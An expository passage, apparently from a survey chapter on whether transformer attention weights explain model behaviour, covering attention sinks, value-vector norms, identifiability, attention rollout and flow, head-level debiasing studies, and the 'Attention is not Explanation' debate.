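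Removing a whole head may also discard useful information. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) compared this with a narrower intervention. For each of 20 heads, Jahan measured how swapping "he" and "she" changed the head's 64-number output, then removed only the four directions that changed most. The WinoBias gap in this table is the average difference between the probabilities of the two pronouns, in percentage points. The StereoSet score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotypical sentence, so 50 means no preference.

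| Model | Change to 20 heads | WinoBias gap | StereoSet score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | None | 15.34 | 60.16 | 71.35 |
| GPT-2 small | Whole output set to zero | 10.50 | 62.30 | 96.31 |
| GPT-2 small | Four directions removed | 9.78 | 61.68 | 75.59 |
| BERT-base | None | 45.97 | 54.75 | 12.11 |
| BERT-base | Whole output set to zero | 20.73 | 56.17 | 13.43 |
| BERT-base | Four directions removed | 19.14 | 55.75 | 11.98 |

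The narrower intervention reduced the gap by 36% in GPT-2 and 58% in BERT. Perplexity rose by 6% in GPT-2, compared with 35% when the heads were set to zero, and fell slightly in BERT. (BERT's figure comes from predicting masked words, so the two models' perplexities are not comparable.)

These are the largest reductions in any study here, but they may overstate the improvement. Jahan used WinoBias to choose the heads, find the directions and measure the result. The gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" can also shrink without any change in the model's preference. If the probabilities were 30% and 15%, halving both would halve the gap, but "he" would still be twice as likely as "she". Scores on StereoSet, which covers race, profession and religion as well as gender, moved slightly away from neutral in both models. Jahan does not claim to have explained the cause of the bias.

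*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) audits a recent method for removing biased heads and finds more serious problems. The method has a model answer questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if the model chooses a group and fair if it declines to choose. The method then removes heads that score highly on unfair answers but not on fair ones.

Alam tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using two versions of the selection rule on each. In three of the four cases, removing the heads made unfair answers slightly or clearly more common. In the fourth, the rate fell by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the responses could no longer be classified, so Alam attributes the fall to damage to the model. Removing heads selected for fair answers reliably made the models decline less often, which shows that the test could detect a change.

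Removing random heads was a poor control unless it was repeated with many different sets. Qwen normally gave unfair answers 76% of the time, and removing different random sets from the same layers gave rates from 64% to 100%. A test with only one random set could therefore have shown anything from a 12-point fall to a 24-point rise.

The audit's map of supposedly biased heads in Qwen had a correlation of −0.95 with a map based only on answer length, which suggested that the heads tracked length. But when Alam varied the length through new instructions, length explained only 1% of the variation in the score among answers to the prompt that asked for a short sentence. The wording and format of the prompt mattered much more, and Alam could not separate fairness from whether the answer named a group. The audit used 60 questions to select heads, compared with 2,516 in the original work, so the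 method may still work at a larger scale.

### How the link relates to the bias

The interventions by Vig and colleagues confirm part of what the 2019 visualisation suggested. In GPT-2 small, where a pronoun attends affects which continuation the model rates as more likely. On average this effect follows occupational stereotypes, and layer 5, head 10 is one of the heads responsible. The interventions don't show that this head resolves "she" to the right person, since matching words by gender association could have the same effect. They also don't show that the head is the main source of gender bias in the model.

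A model can produce biased output without a stereotyped attention link. "The nurse said that" mentions only one person, so attention from "that" cannot favour a nurse over a doctor. A head could give "nurse" a weight of 0.6, and give "doctor" the same weight in "The doctor said that". The two visualisations would look identical, but the value vectors for "nurse" and "doctor" would differ, so the head could still raise the probability of "she" after the first phrase and "he" after the second.

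Vig and colleagues found evidence that the occupation word's vector matters in such sentences. When they changed individual entries of the vector at "nurse" to their values for "man", the largest effects came from the initial word vector and the first layer. Changing 4% of the entries across the model had as much effect as changing all of them. Attention weights can also fail to show that a model uses gender. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention on gendered words while still relying on them.

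A stereotyped link is not enough to produce biased output either, because its effect depends on what the head adds to the token's representation. Layer 4, head 6 also has one of the three largest indirect effects, but it attends to the anti-stereotypical candidate, linking "she" to "farmer" and "he" to "nurse" in the sentence about the nurse and the farmer. Someone looking for bias in a visualisation might take it for a head that corrects the stereotype.

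However, the intervention suggests that a link from "she" to "nurse" in this head works against the stereotype. Replacing the head's attention weights for "she" with those for "he" moves its attention from "farmer" to "nurse", and on average this kind of change makes the anti-stereotypical continuation more likely. The head may suppress continuations that fit the word it attends to, much as the negative name movers suppress names, but Vig and colleagues did not examine its output.

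## Why a weight does not show what a head moves

An attention visualisation shows a head's weights but not the vectors they multiply, so a heavy line may represent very little information if the vector is short. Because the output depends on both, very different weights can produce the same output. In a later layer, the vector at "Mary" may carry information about other words, which the line to "Mary" does not show.

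### Long and short vectors

Let f(xⱼ) be the vector that a head would add to the residual stream if it gave all its attention to token j. Apart from a constant that BERT and GPT-2 add to each value vector, this is W_O W_V xⱼ, the OV part applied to the residual stream at that token. Token j contributes Aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) to the head's output at token i.

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to [SEP] and 0.2 to "letter", and f is (0.1, 0) for [SEP] and (0, 3) for "letter". The contributions are (0.08, 0) and (0, 0.6). "Letter" gets a quarter of the weight that [SEP] gets, but its contribution is 7.5 times as long.

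Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring each contribution by its length, or norm:

‖Aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = Aᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖

In a test of BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues' data, the vector length ‖f(x)‖ had a standard deviation of 22% of its mean in the average head. In the head where the length varied most, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

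Some of this variation follows word frequency. Rarer words tend to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight is only 0.06. Very common words therefore contribute less in BERT mainly because their vectors are short, which a visualisation of the weights would not show.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on a task with known answers. In a German-to-English translation model, they used attention to work out which German word corresponds to each English one, then compared these matches with a reference set. The lengths of the contributions gave more accurate matches than attention weights, which earlier studies had found to be noisy.

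### Attention to [SEP] and to the first token

The length of the vectors matters most for the tokens that receive the most attention. Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP]. Most of their inputs had 128 tokens, two of which were [SEP], so evenly spread attention would have given those two tokens about 1/64 of the total.

Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to [SEP] when its usual function doesn't apply. For example, in head 8-10, which links direct objects to their verbs, most words that aren't nouns attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues doubted that [SEP] collects a summary of the text for other heads to use, because it would have to attend widely to build one, but it gives more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP].

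"What Does BERT Look At?" calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to [SEP] would have very little effect on the loss.

This was puzzling, since a token with more than half of the weight would normally dominate a weighted sum. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors at [SEP] are short, and shortest where the weights are large:

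| Token receiving attention | Rank correlation between attention weight and ‖f(x)‖ |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

The large weights on [SEP] are largely offset by the short length of its vectors, so it contributes little. For ordinary words, weight and vector length are almost unrelated, so an attention visualisation is a fairly good guide to how much each word contributes. In a typical head, a noun with a weight of 0.6 almost certainly contributes more than one with a weight of 0.1, because the lengths of their vectors are unlikely to differ by a factor of six.

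GPT-2 has no [SEP], and its heads use the first token of the text in a similar way. Vig and Belinkov found that this token receives 57% of all attention in GPT-2 small, and over 97% in some heads. They called this null attention because attention seemed to go there by default when nothing elsewhere was relevant.

Null attention still affects a head's output, because the weights must sum to 1. In the example above, "letter" contributes (0, 0.6) when [SEP] gets 0.8 of the weight. If [SEP] got none, "letter" would contribute (0, 3). A heavy line to [SEP] therefore shows that the head is adding little at this token. The gradient test by Clark and colleagues could not detect this, because it measured the effect of changing one weight while the others stayed the same.

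### Why attention sinks form

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, gave null attention its current name, the "attention sink". They were trying to save memory on long texts by keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. When they kept only those of the last 1,024 tokens of a book, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B rose to 5,158, so high that its predictions were useless. When they kept those of the first four tokens and the last 1,020, it fell to 5.40.

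The meaning of the first four tokens made little difference, since replacing them with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure to softmax. If the first token takes 0.9 of the weight in some head, removing it makes the other weights ten times as large, and later layers receive a much stronger signal than they did in training. They suggest that the sink forms at the start of the text because every later token can attend to it.

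Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found sinks in every family of GPT-like models they examined. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of its attention on average. In GPT-2 XL, 77% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 70% on random tokens. They also found that the first token's value vectors in LLaMA3-8B are much shorter than average, as Kobayashi and colleagues had found for [SEP] in BERT.

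They then trained small models with an extra slot in each head. The slot had a learned key, but its value was fixed at zero, so attention to it could move nothing. The sink moved from the first token to this slot, which took more than 0.3 of the attention in 73% of heads, and the model predicted text as well as before. When the researchers gave the slot a long fixed value vector, the sink moved back to the first token. Models seem to learn to put spare attention where it adds least to the head's output.

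Sinks almost disappeared when Gu and colleagues scored each token separately, so that the weights no longer had to sum to 1. In models with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2%, while the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. This is strong evidence that requiring the weights to sum to 1 causes much of the attention to the first token.

None of these experiments explains how GPT-2 small directs its attention to the first token. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced this to the query bias, a constant vector that GPT-2 adds to every query in a head. The dot product of this bias with a token's key raises or lowers that token's score by the same amount for every query. The first feed-forward layer turns the first token's position vector into a few very large numbers, and in most heads in later layers these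 produce a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias.

They tested this account on 300 short texts by measuring how much attention tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first position. They averaged this over all heads in layers 4 to 11, counting layers from 1.

| Change to GPT-2 small | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Word vector of the first token set to zero | 0.561 |
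| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| First position vector replaced by the second | 0.017 |

The first token gets attention by default, mostly because of its position, and which word it is makes almost no difference. Any other token has to outscore this default. A line from "she" to a first token such as "Mary" may therefore have little to do with either word. To see whether a head links the two, a reader can put another word before "Mary".

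### When sinks are useful

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks prevent a problem they call over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information from different tokens, so after many layers the vectors at different positions could become too similar to be useful. A head that attends mostly to a short vector slows this mixing because it leaves the residual stream nearly unchanged.

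For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the token that marks the start of the text. The value vector is longest at the apostrophe and shortest at the start token, so the head has a large effect after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise. Barbero and colleagues also changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other tokens. The change spread much further through the model when they removed the start token.

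Their account predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they found both. The share of heads with a very strong sink was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version. In models they trained themselves, sinks were nearly absent when the training texts were only 128 tokens long.

Removing a sink can also make a model's predictions much worse. One of their models always had a start token in training, and its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 when they left the token out. But this model had never processed text without the token, so the result doesn't prove that language models in general need sinks. A model trained without a start token formed a sink at the first ordinary token and reached a loss of 2.70.

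In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the heads another way to stay inactive. They added a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. The first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76, whereas using the same number of added parameters for extra query heads lowered it only to 5.95. The gated models also did better on long texts. Models seem to benefit from being able to switch a head off, but they don't need a sink to do it.

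Attention to a sink can carry information. The acronym experiments showed that GPT-2 small can use small differences in how much attention tokens give to the first token to determine those tokens' positions. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites recent work arguing that sinks carry information about the whole input.

### Different weights, same output

Different attention weights can also produce the same output. Suppose a head's values are single numbers, and three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0, 1, 0) put everything on the middle token and give an output of 1. The weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) put nothing on it, but the output is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2, which is also 1. Visualisations of the two would have no lines in common, but the rest of the model would receive the same number.

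These are two of infinitely many sets of weights that give the same output. Adding any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights changes neither their sum, because 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, nor the output, because 1 × 0 − 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 0. Starting from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), for instance, we can add up to 0.3 times this vector before the middle weight becomes negative.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that the same thing happens in real heads if the text is long enough. They call a head's weights identifiable if its output determines them uniquely. The proof has three steps:

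1. For a text of n tokens, put the vectors f(x₁) to f(xₙ) in the rows of a matrix T. If a is the row of weights for one token, the head's output is aT. A second set of weights a + b gives the same output if bT = 0.
2. Each row of T has 768 numbers, but all of them come from a value vector with only 64. The condition bT = 0 therefore amounts to at most 64 independent equations in n unknowns. If n is greater than 64, at least n − 64 independent directions for b satisfy it.
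3. The new weights must also sum to 1, so the entries of b must sum to 0. This adds one equation and leaves at least n − 65 directions. The new weights must not be negative either, but softmax makes every original weight greater than 0, so a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed.

So with 66 or more tokens, infinitely many sets of valid weights give the same output. The same count applies to the example with single-number values, where 3 tokens minus 1 value dimension minus 1 leaves one free direction. In BERT, every head has at least 63 free directions for an input of 128 tokens and at least 447 for an input of 512.

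Most published pictures show much shorter texts. The Wikipedia sentences that Vig and Belinkov used average 27.7 tokens, so the proof does not apply to a typical one. In GPT-2, the number of weights a token has depends on its position. The tenth token has only ten weights however long the text is, so the proof covers weights only from the 66th token onwards.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) also objects that Brunner and colleagues considered only how a head uses its weights, not how it computes them. A head computes its weights from queries and keys of limited size, so it may be unable to produce some of the alternative weights that the proof allows.

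The proof also doesn't make the weights themselves uncertain. For a given text, GPT-2 computes one set of weights in each head, and anyone can record them exactly. They are the true coefficients in the weighted sum, not estimates of them, so as a report of routing they are more reliable than most other measures of what a model does. The proof concerns the reverse inference. A head's output may be the same as it would have been under different routing, in which case one can't argue that the model needed this particular pattern to produce it. (Whether a trained model's prediction survives a change in attention is a separate, experimental question.)

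### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They split the weights into two perpendicular parts, one of which satisfies bT = 0. The other part is what they call effective attention:

effective attention = a − (projection of a onto the directions where bT = 0)

In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, both (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) have the effective attention (0, 0.2, 0.4). This gives the same output as they do, since 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. However, its weights sum to 0.6 instead of 1, and in other cases some may be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant whose weights are positive and sum to 1.

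In BERT, effective attention matches the ordinary weights on inputs of fewer than 64 tokens and differs from them more as inputs get longer. It lacks the large peak at [SEP] that the ordinary weights show in the middle layers. It also lacks their peak at punctuation in the last three layers. This agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring vector lengths.

Effective attention can show that a peak in the weights made no difference to the output, but it can't show where the head read from. In the example, it is largest for the third token even when the head gave all its weight to the second. Effective attention consists of the smallest numbers that reproduce the output, so it tends to be larger for tokens with large values, whether or not the head attended to them.

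### What a position holds in later layers

Attention visualisations label each position with its input token, but by the later layers the residual stream at that position also holds information from other tokens.

Suppose that in one layer "said" gives 0.8 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.2 to itself, while "she" attends only to itself. In the next layer, "she" gives 0.8 to "said" and 0.2 to itself. If the heads just copied the vectors they attend to in these proportions, 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of the final vector at "she" would come from "Mary" and 16% from "said". A visualisation of the second layer would show a heavy line from "she" to "said" and none to "Mary".

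To measure mixing in BERT-base, Brunner and colleagues calculated how sensitive the vector at each position is to small changes in each input word, and expressed the results as shares that sum to 100%. A position's own word had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another word had a larger share than the position's own word at 30% of positions.

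Even so, a vector can depend on dozens of words and still identify the original one. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to convert each last-layer vector back to its input vector, then looked for the nearest word in the same input. This found the right word 93% of the time. So it is reasonable to label a position "Mary", but a head that attends there may be using information other than the name.

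### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input words. Both begin by averaging the weights over all heads in a layer. They then allow for the residual stream, which carries each position's vector forward, by mixing the averaged weights Aₗ of layer l equally with the identity matrix I:

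Âₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer back to the first:

R = Â_L ⋯ Â₂ Â₁

An entry of R is the sum of the values of all routes from an input word to a final position, where a route's value is the product of the weights along it. Attention flow instead treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and finds the most that can pass between the same two points. A single route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe.

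In the example, halving the weights and adding the residual stream gives "said" a weight of 0.4 on "Mary" and 0.6 on itself in the first layer. In the second layer, "she" has a weight of 0.4 on "said" and 0.6 on itself.

| Measure of what "she" draws on | Mary | said | she |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights in the second layer | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Attention rollout | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Attention flow | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

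Both methods recover the link to "Mary". Rollout gives shares that sum to 1, but flow does not, because it is calculated for each word on its own. Flow also often separates the words less clearly.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the rank correlation between these changes and each method's scores, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

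| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The weights do best in the first layer, where each position still holds its own word, and fail in the third. By the last layer, rollout and flow are much better. This advantage did not carry over to DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, in classifying reviews as positive or negative. The correlations with importance, as measured by the model's gradients, were 0.09 for the weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

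The two methods correct for mixing but still use only the weights. They treat every vector as equally long, ignore the feed-forward layers, and assume that the residual stream always supplies half of the result. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) states that rollout describes propagation under its own approximation, not what happens to a model's vectors. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout gives the same result whichever answer scores highest. Rollout therefore could not explain why a model chose "them" over "her".

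Attention sinks make rollout especially misleading for GPT-2. Suppose every later token gave 57% of its attention to the first token in each of the 12 layers. Mixing with the identity matrix would halve this, so each layer would shift 28.5% of the attribution still on later tokens to the first token. None would shift back, because the first token can attend only to itself. After 12 layers, rollout would attribute 1 − 0.715¹² ≈ 98% of each final vector to the first token, most of it through attention that may have moved almost no information. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods are biased towards early tokens in models like GPT-2, and recommend adjusting for the number of tokens each position can attend to, but that adjustment would not remove the sink.

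### Recovering the content

The lengths of the vectors are not enough to show what a head moves, because vectors can cancel. If two tokens contribute (0, 0.6) and (0, −0.6), the vectors are equally long but add up to zero.

OV analysis takes direction into account. If u is the vector that the model uses to score some next word, then the direct contribution of token j to that word's score, leaving out layer normalisation, is

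Aᵢⱼ · (u · f(xⱼ))

In the worked example with "Mary said she", the weights were 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The output matrix turns the three value vectors into (1, −1, 0) for "Mary", (0, 0, 1) for "said" and (1, −1, 1) for "she". "Mary" has the largest weight and the longest contribution. But "Mary" adds nothing to the score of a word with u = (0, 0, 1), while "said" adds 0.09 and "she" adds 0.24. "Mary" lowers the score of a word with u = (0, 1, 0) by 0.67.

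The copying tests on name movers and letter movers use this kind of calculation. The tests work well for these heads because they write directly to the next-token scores. The calculation is less informative for a head such as an S-inhibition head, which mainly changes where later heads attend.

A further difficulty is that f(xⱼ) combines everything the head takes from a position, which in a later layer may include a name, its gender and information from neighbouring words. One way to separate these is to break the residual stream into features with a second network, as Kissane and colleagues did with the outputs of attention layers. Each feature is a fixed direction that ideally has one recognisable meaning. If feature p has strength sₚ and direction dₚ at token j, then the head's output from that token is approximately

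Aᵢⱼ Σₚ sₚ W_OV dₚ

Each term gives the effect of one feature. A head might move the gender of "Mary" but not the name itself. The term for gender would then be large and the term for the name close to zero.

Features can also help explain the weight. Before scaling and softmax, the score between two tokens is a dot product of a query and a key, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features, one from each token:

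score ≈ Σₚ Σᵣ tₚ sᵣ (dₚ · W_QK dᵣ)

Here tₚ is the strength of feature p at the token that attends, and sᵣ is the strength of feature r at the token it attends to. In the worked example, the score between "she" and "Mary" was 4. If 3 of this came from the pair "feminine pronoun" and "female name", and 1 from "pronoun" and "start of sentence", the head would be matching mainly by gender. If the figures were reversed, it would be matching mainly by position, but the line in the visualisation would be the same.

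Researchers at Anthropic used this kind of decomposition in 2025 to trace attention through interactions between features. The method depends on how well the second network represents the model. The features usually leave out part of the residual stream, and people have to judge what each feature means from the texts in which it is active, much as Vig and Belinkov judged heads from their top-ranked sentences.

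## Whether different attention would give the same prediction

With a long enough text, an attention head can produce the same output from many different sets of weights. That does not settle whether a trained model would make the same prediction with different attention weights. Researchers began to test this directly in 2019. Jain and Wallace (2019) reported in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different weights often left the prediction unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that no trained model had produced those weights.

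The main experiments on both sides used recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer, not BERT or GPT-2. Most of these classifiers were BiLSTMs. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector at each word. A BiLSTM runs one LSTM forwards and another backwards and joins their vectors, so the vector hₜ at word t can hold information from the whole text. The attention layer gives each word one weight αₜ, and the model predicts from the weighted sum:

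ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜ hₜ)

Here θ is a learned vector, and σ converts the score into a probability. The prediction depends on the text only through this sum, whereas GPT-2 small has 144 heads and a residual stream that carries information past all of them. Attention therefore seems more likely to explain predictions in a BiLSTM.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace wanted to know whether attention weights are faithful explanations. If they are, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should give different predictions. Jain and Wallace tested both expectations on tasks that included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, recognising diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions.

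"Attention is not Explanation" compares attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One is the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in the word's input, here with the attention weights held fixed. The other is the change in the prediction when the word is left out. The paper ranks the words by each measure and compares the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

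For contrast, they also trained models with an averaging encoder, which processes each word separately before attention combines the results. The ranges in this table cover the two classes in each task.

| Task | BiLSTM attention and gradients | BiLSTM attention and leaving words out | Averaging encoder's attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
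| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anaemia (hospital records) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. For the averaging encoder on the same reviews, the figure is about 83%. Jain and Wallace suspected that agreement is lower for the BiLSTM because each of its vectors can contain information from every word, while a heatmap assigns each vector's weight to a single word.

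Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and ranking these more or less arbitrarily could lower τ. But this should also lower the agreement between gradients and leaving words out, and those two measures usually agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that attention might still agree with both measures on the few most important words, and they didn't claim that gradients are the true measure of importance.

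### Different weights, same prediction

To test whether different attention would change the prediction, Jain and Wallace kept the BiLSTM's vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times. The prediction often barely changed, even when one word had originally received a large share of the attention.

They then searched for adversarial weights, meaning weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

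JSD(α, β) = ½ Σₜ αₜ ln(αₜ/mₜ) + ½ Σₜ βₜ ln(βₜ/mₜ), where mₜ = ½(αₜ + βₜ)

This is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets. For many texts, the search found weights whose difference from the originals was close to this maximum.

In one example, a film reviewer calls the film a waste of time. The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heatmap highlighted "waste", which looks like a sensible reason. The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either is misleading.

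A small invented example shows how this can happen. The classifier's score is a weighted average of the scores θ · hₜ that each vector would get alone. The vectors in one model mix information from all three words, while those in the other keep the words separate.

| Word | Score in the mixing model | Score in the separate model | Original weight | Changed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what | −4.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
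| a | −4.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| waste | −4.6 | −4.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In the mixing model, changing the weights raises the probability of a positive review from 0.010 to 0.011. No set of weights could take it outside the range from 0.008 to 0.011, because an average must lie between the lowest and highest scores. In the separate model, the same change raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.39.

Later work supports this account of the BiLSTMs. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the dispute, describes a study by Tutek and Šnajder in which all the words had roughly the same influence on the prediction. Mohankumar and colleagues found that an LSTM's vectors for different words were very similar. When they trained LSTMs to keep the vectors distinct, erasing the most attended words changed the decision more easily.

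The diabetes task was an exception. When a model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing its attention weights often changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in these patients' records are strong evidence of the diagnosis, and the predicted probability of diabetes falls when the model doesn't attend to them.

### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard. They asked only whether attention identifies the important vectors among those that enter the attention layer, not whether it identifies the important words. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted a review's rating. They tested each classifier's last attention layer, which attended to words in some classifiers and to whole sentences in others.

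In one test, they set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the model chose a different class. They did the same with the weight of a randomly chosen item. In recurrent models that attended to sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. When only one removal changed the decision, it was usually that of the most attended item. So the largest weight carries some information, but the decision seldom depends on that item alone, partly because several sentences in a review may express the same opinion.

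Serrano and Smith then removed items in descending order of attention until the decision changed. If that order reflects importance, a few removals should be enough. They compared it with an order based on gradients, which measure how much a small change in each attention weight affects the decision. In 10 of the 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the number of texts for which the gradient order needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number for which the attention order did.

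In recurrent models that attended to words, a surprisingly large share of the words had to be removed before the decision changed, whatever the order of removal. Models with convolutional encoders, which mix only neighbouring words, changed their decisions after far fewer removals, and models with no encoder after fewer still. In the models with no encoder, attention identified the words that mattered to the decision about as well as gradients did, or better. Jain and Wallace found the same pattern with the averaging encoder, which again suggests that mixing words before the attention layer is much of the reason attention weights are a poor guide to predictions.

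Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator". They did not test models with several heads per layer. They warned that checking whether the decision changes would be too coarse a test for a language model, because almost any edit can change which of thousands of words ranks first. The circuit studies of GPT-2 avoid this problem by measuring the logit difference.

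### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison with gradients convincing and left it alone. Their objections concern the changed weights.

They point out that a BiLSTM computes its attention weights from its vectors, using parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace replaced this computation with a separate search for new weights for each text, so they never showed that one trained model could attend so differently across a whole dataset and still make the same predictions.

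Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject the requirement that an explanation be unique. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces them to a single number, so many sets of weights unsurprisingly give the same number. In their view, attention can provide "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", and a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

The objection about trained models is a good reason not to treat the adversarial weights as an equally plausible account of what the model did. Jain and Wallace admitted that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce such weights. But the objection doesn't remove the causal result. If a prediction stays at 0.01 when nearly all the attention moves elsewhere, the prediction did not depend on the original pattern, wherever the new weights came from.

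The argument that a prediction can have several explanations works best when the text contains several reasons for it. A review may say both that the acting was poor and that the plot made no sense, and a heatmap that highlights either phrase gives a true but partial account. The case of "waste" and "was" is different because "was" does not indicate the quality of a film. Attention to "was" could support a negative prediction only because the vector at that position contains information from other words.

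### Four tests of trained attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests for deciding when attention is informative and ran them on BiLSTMs for the six tasks in the table above. They began with a model that had to give every word the same weight. Scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Task | Ordinary attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
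| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Learned attention barely helps on the two news tasks, so it is unsurprising that changing it makes no difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks from their later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", but kept SST as a borderline case. Performance drops most without learned attention on Diabetes, which is also the task where Jain and Wallace had the most trouble finding adversarial weights.

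Next, they trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied a good deal between models for patients without diabetes, which makes very different adversarial weights less remarkable for those patients.

The next test gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter forced this network to combine the words using weights from another source, both in training and in testing:

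| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarially trained BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

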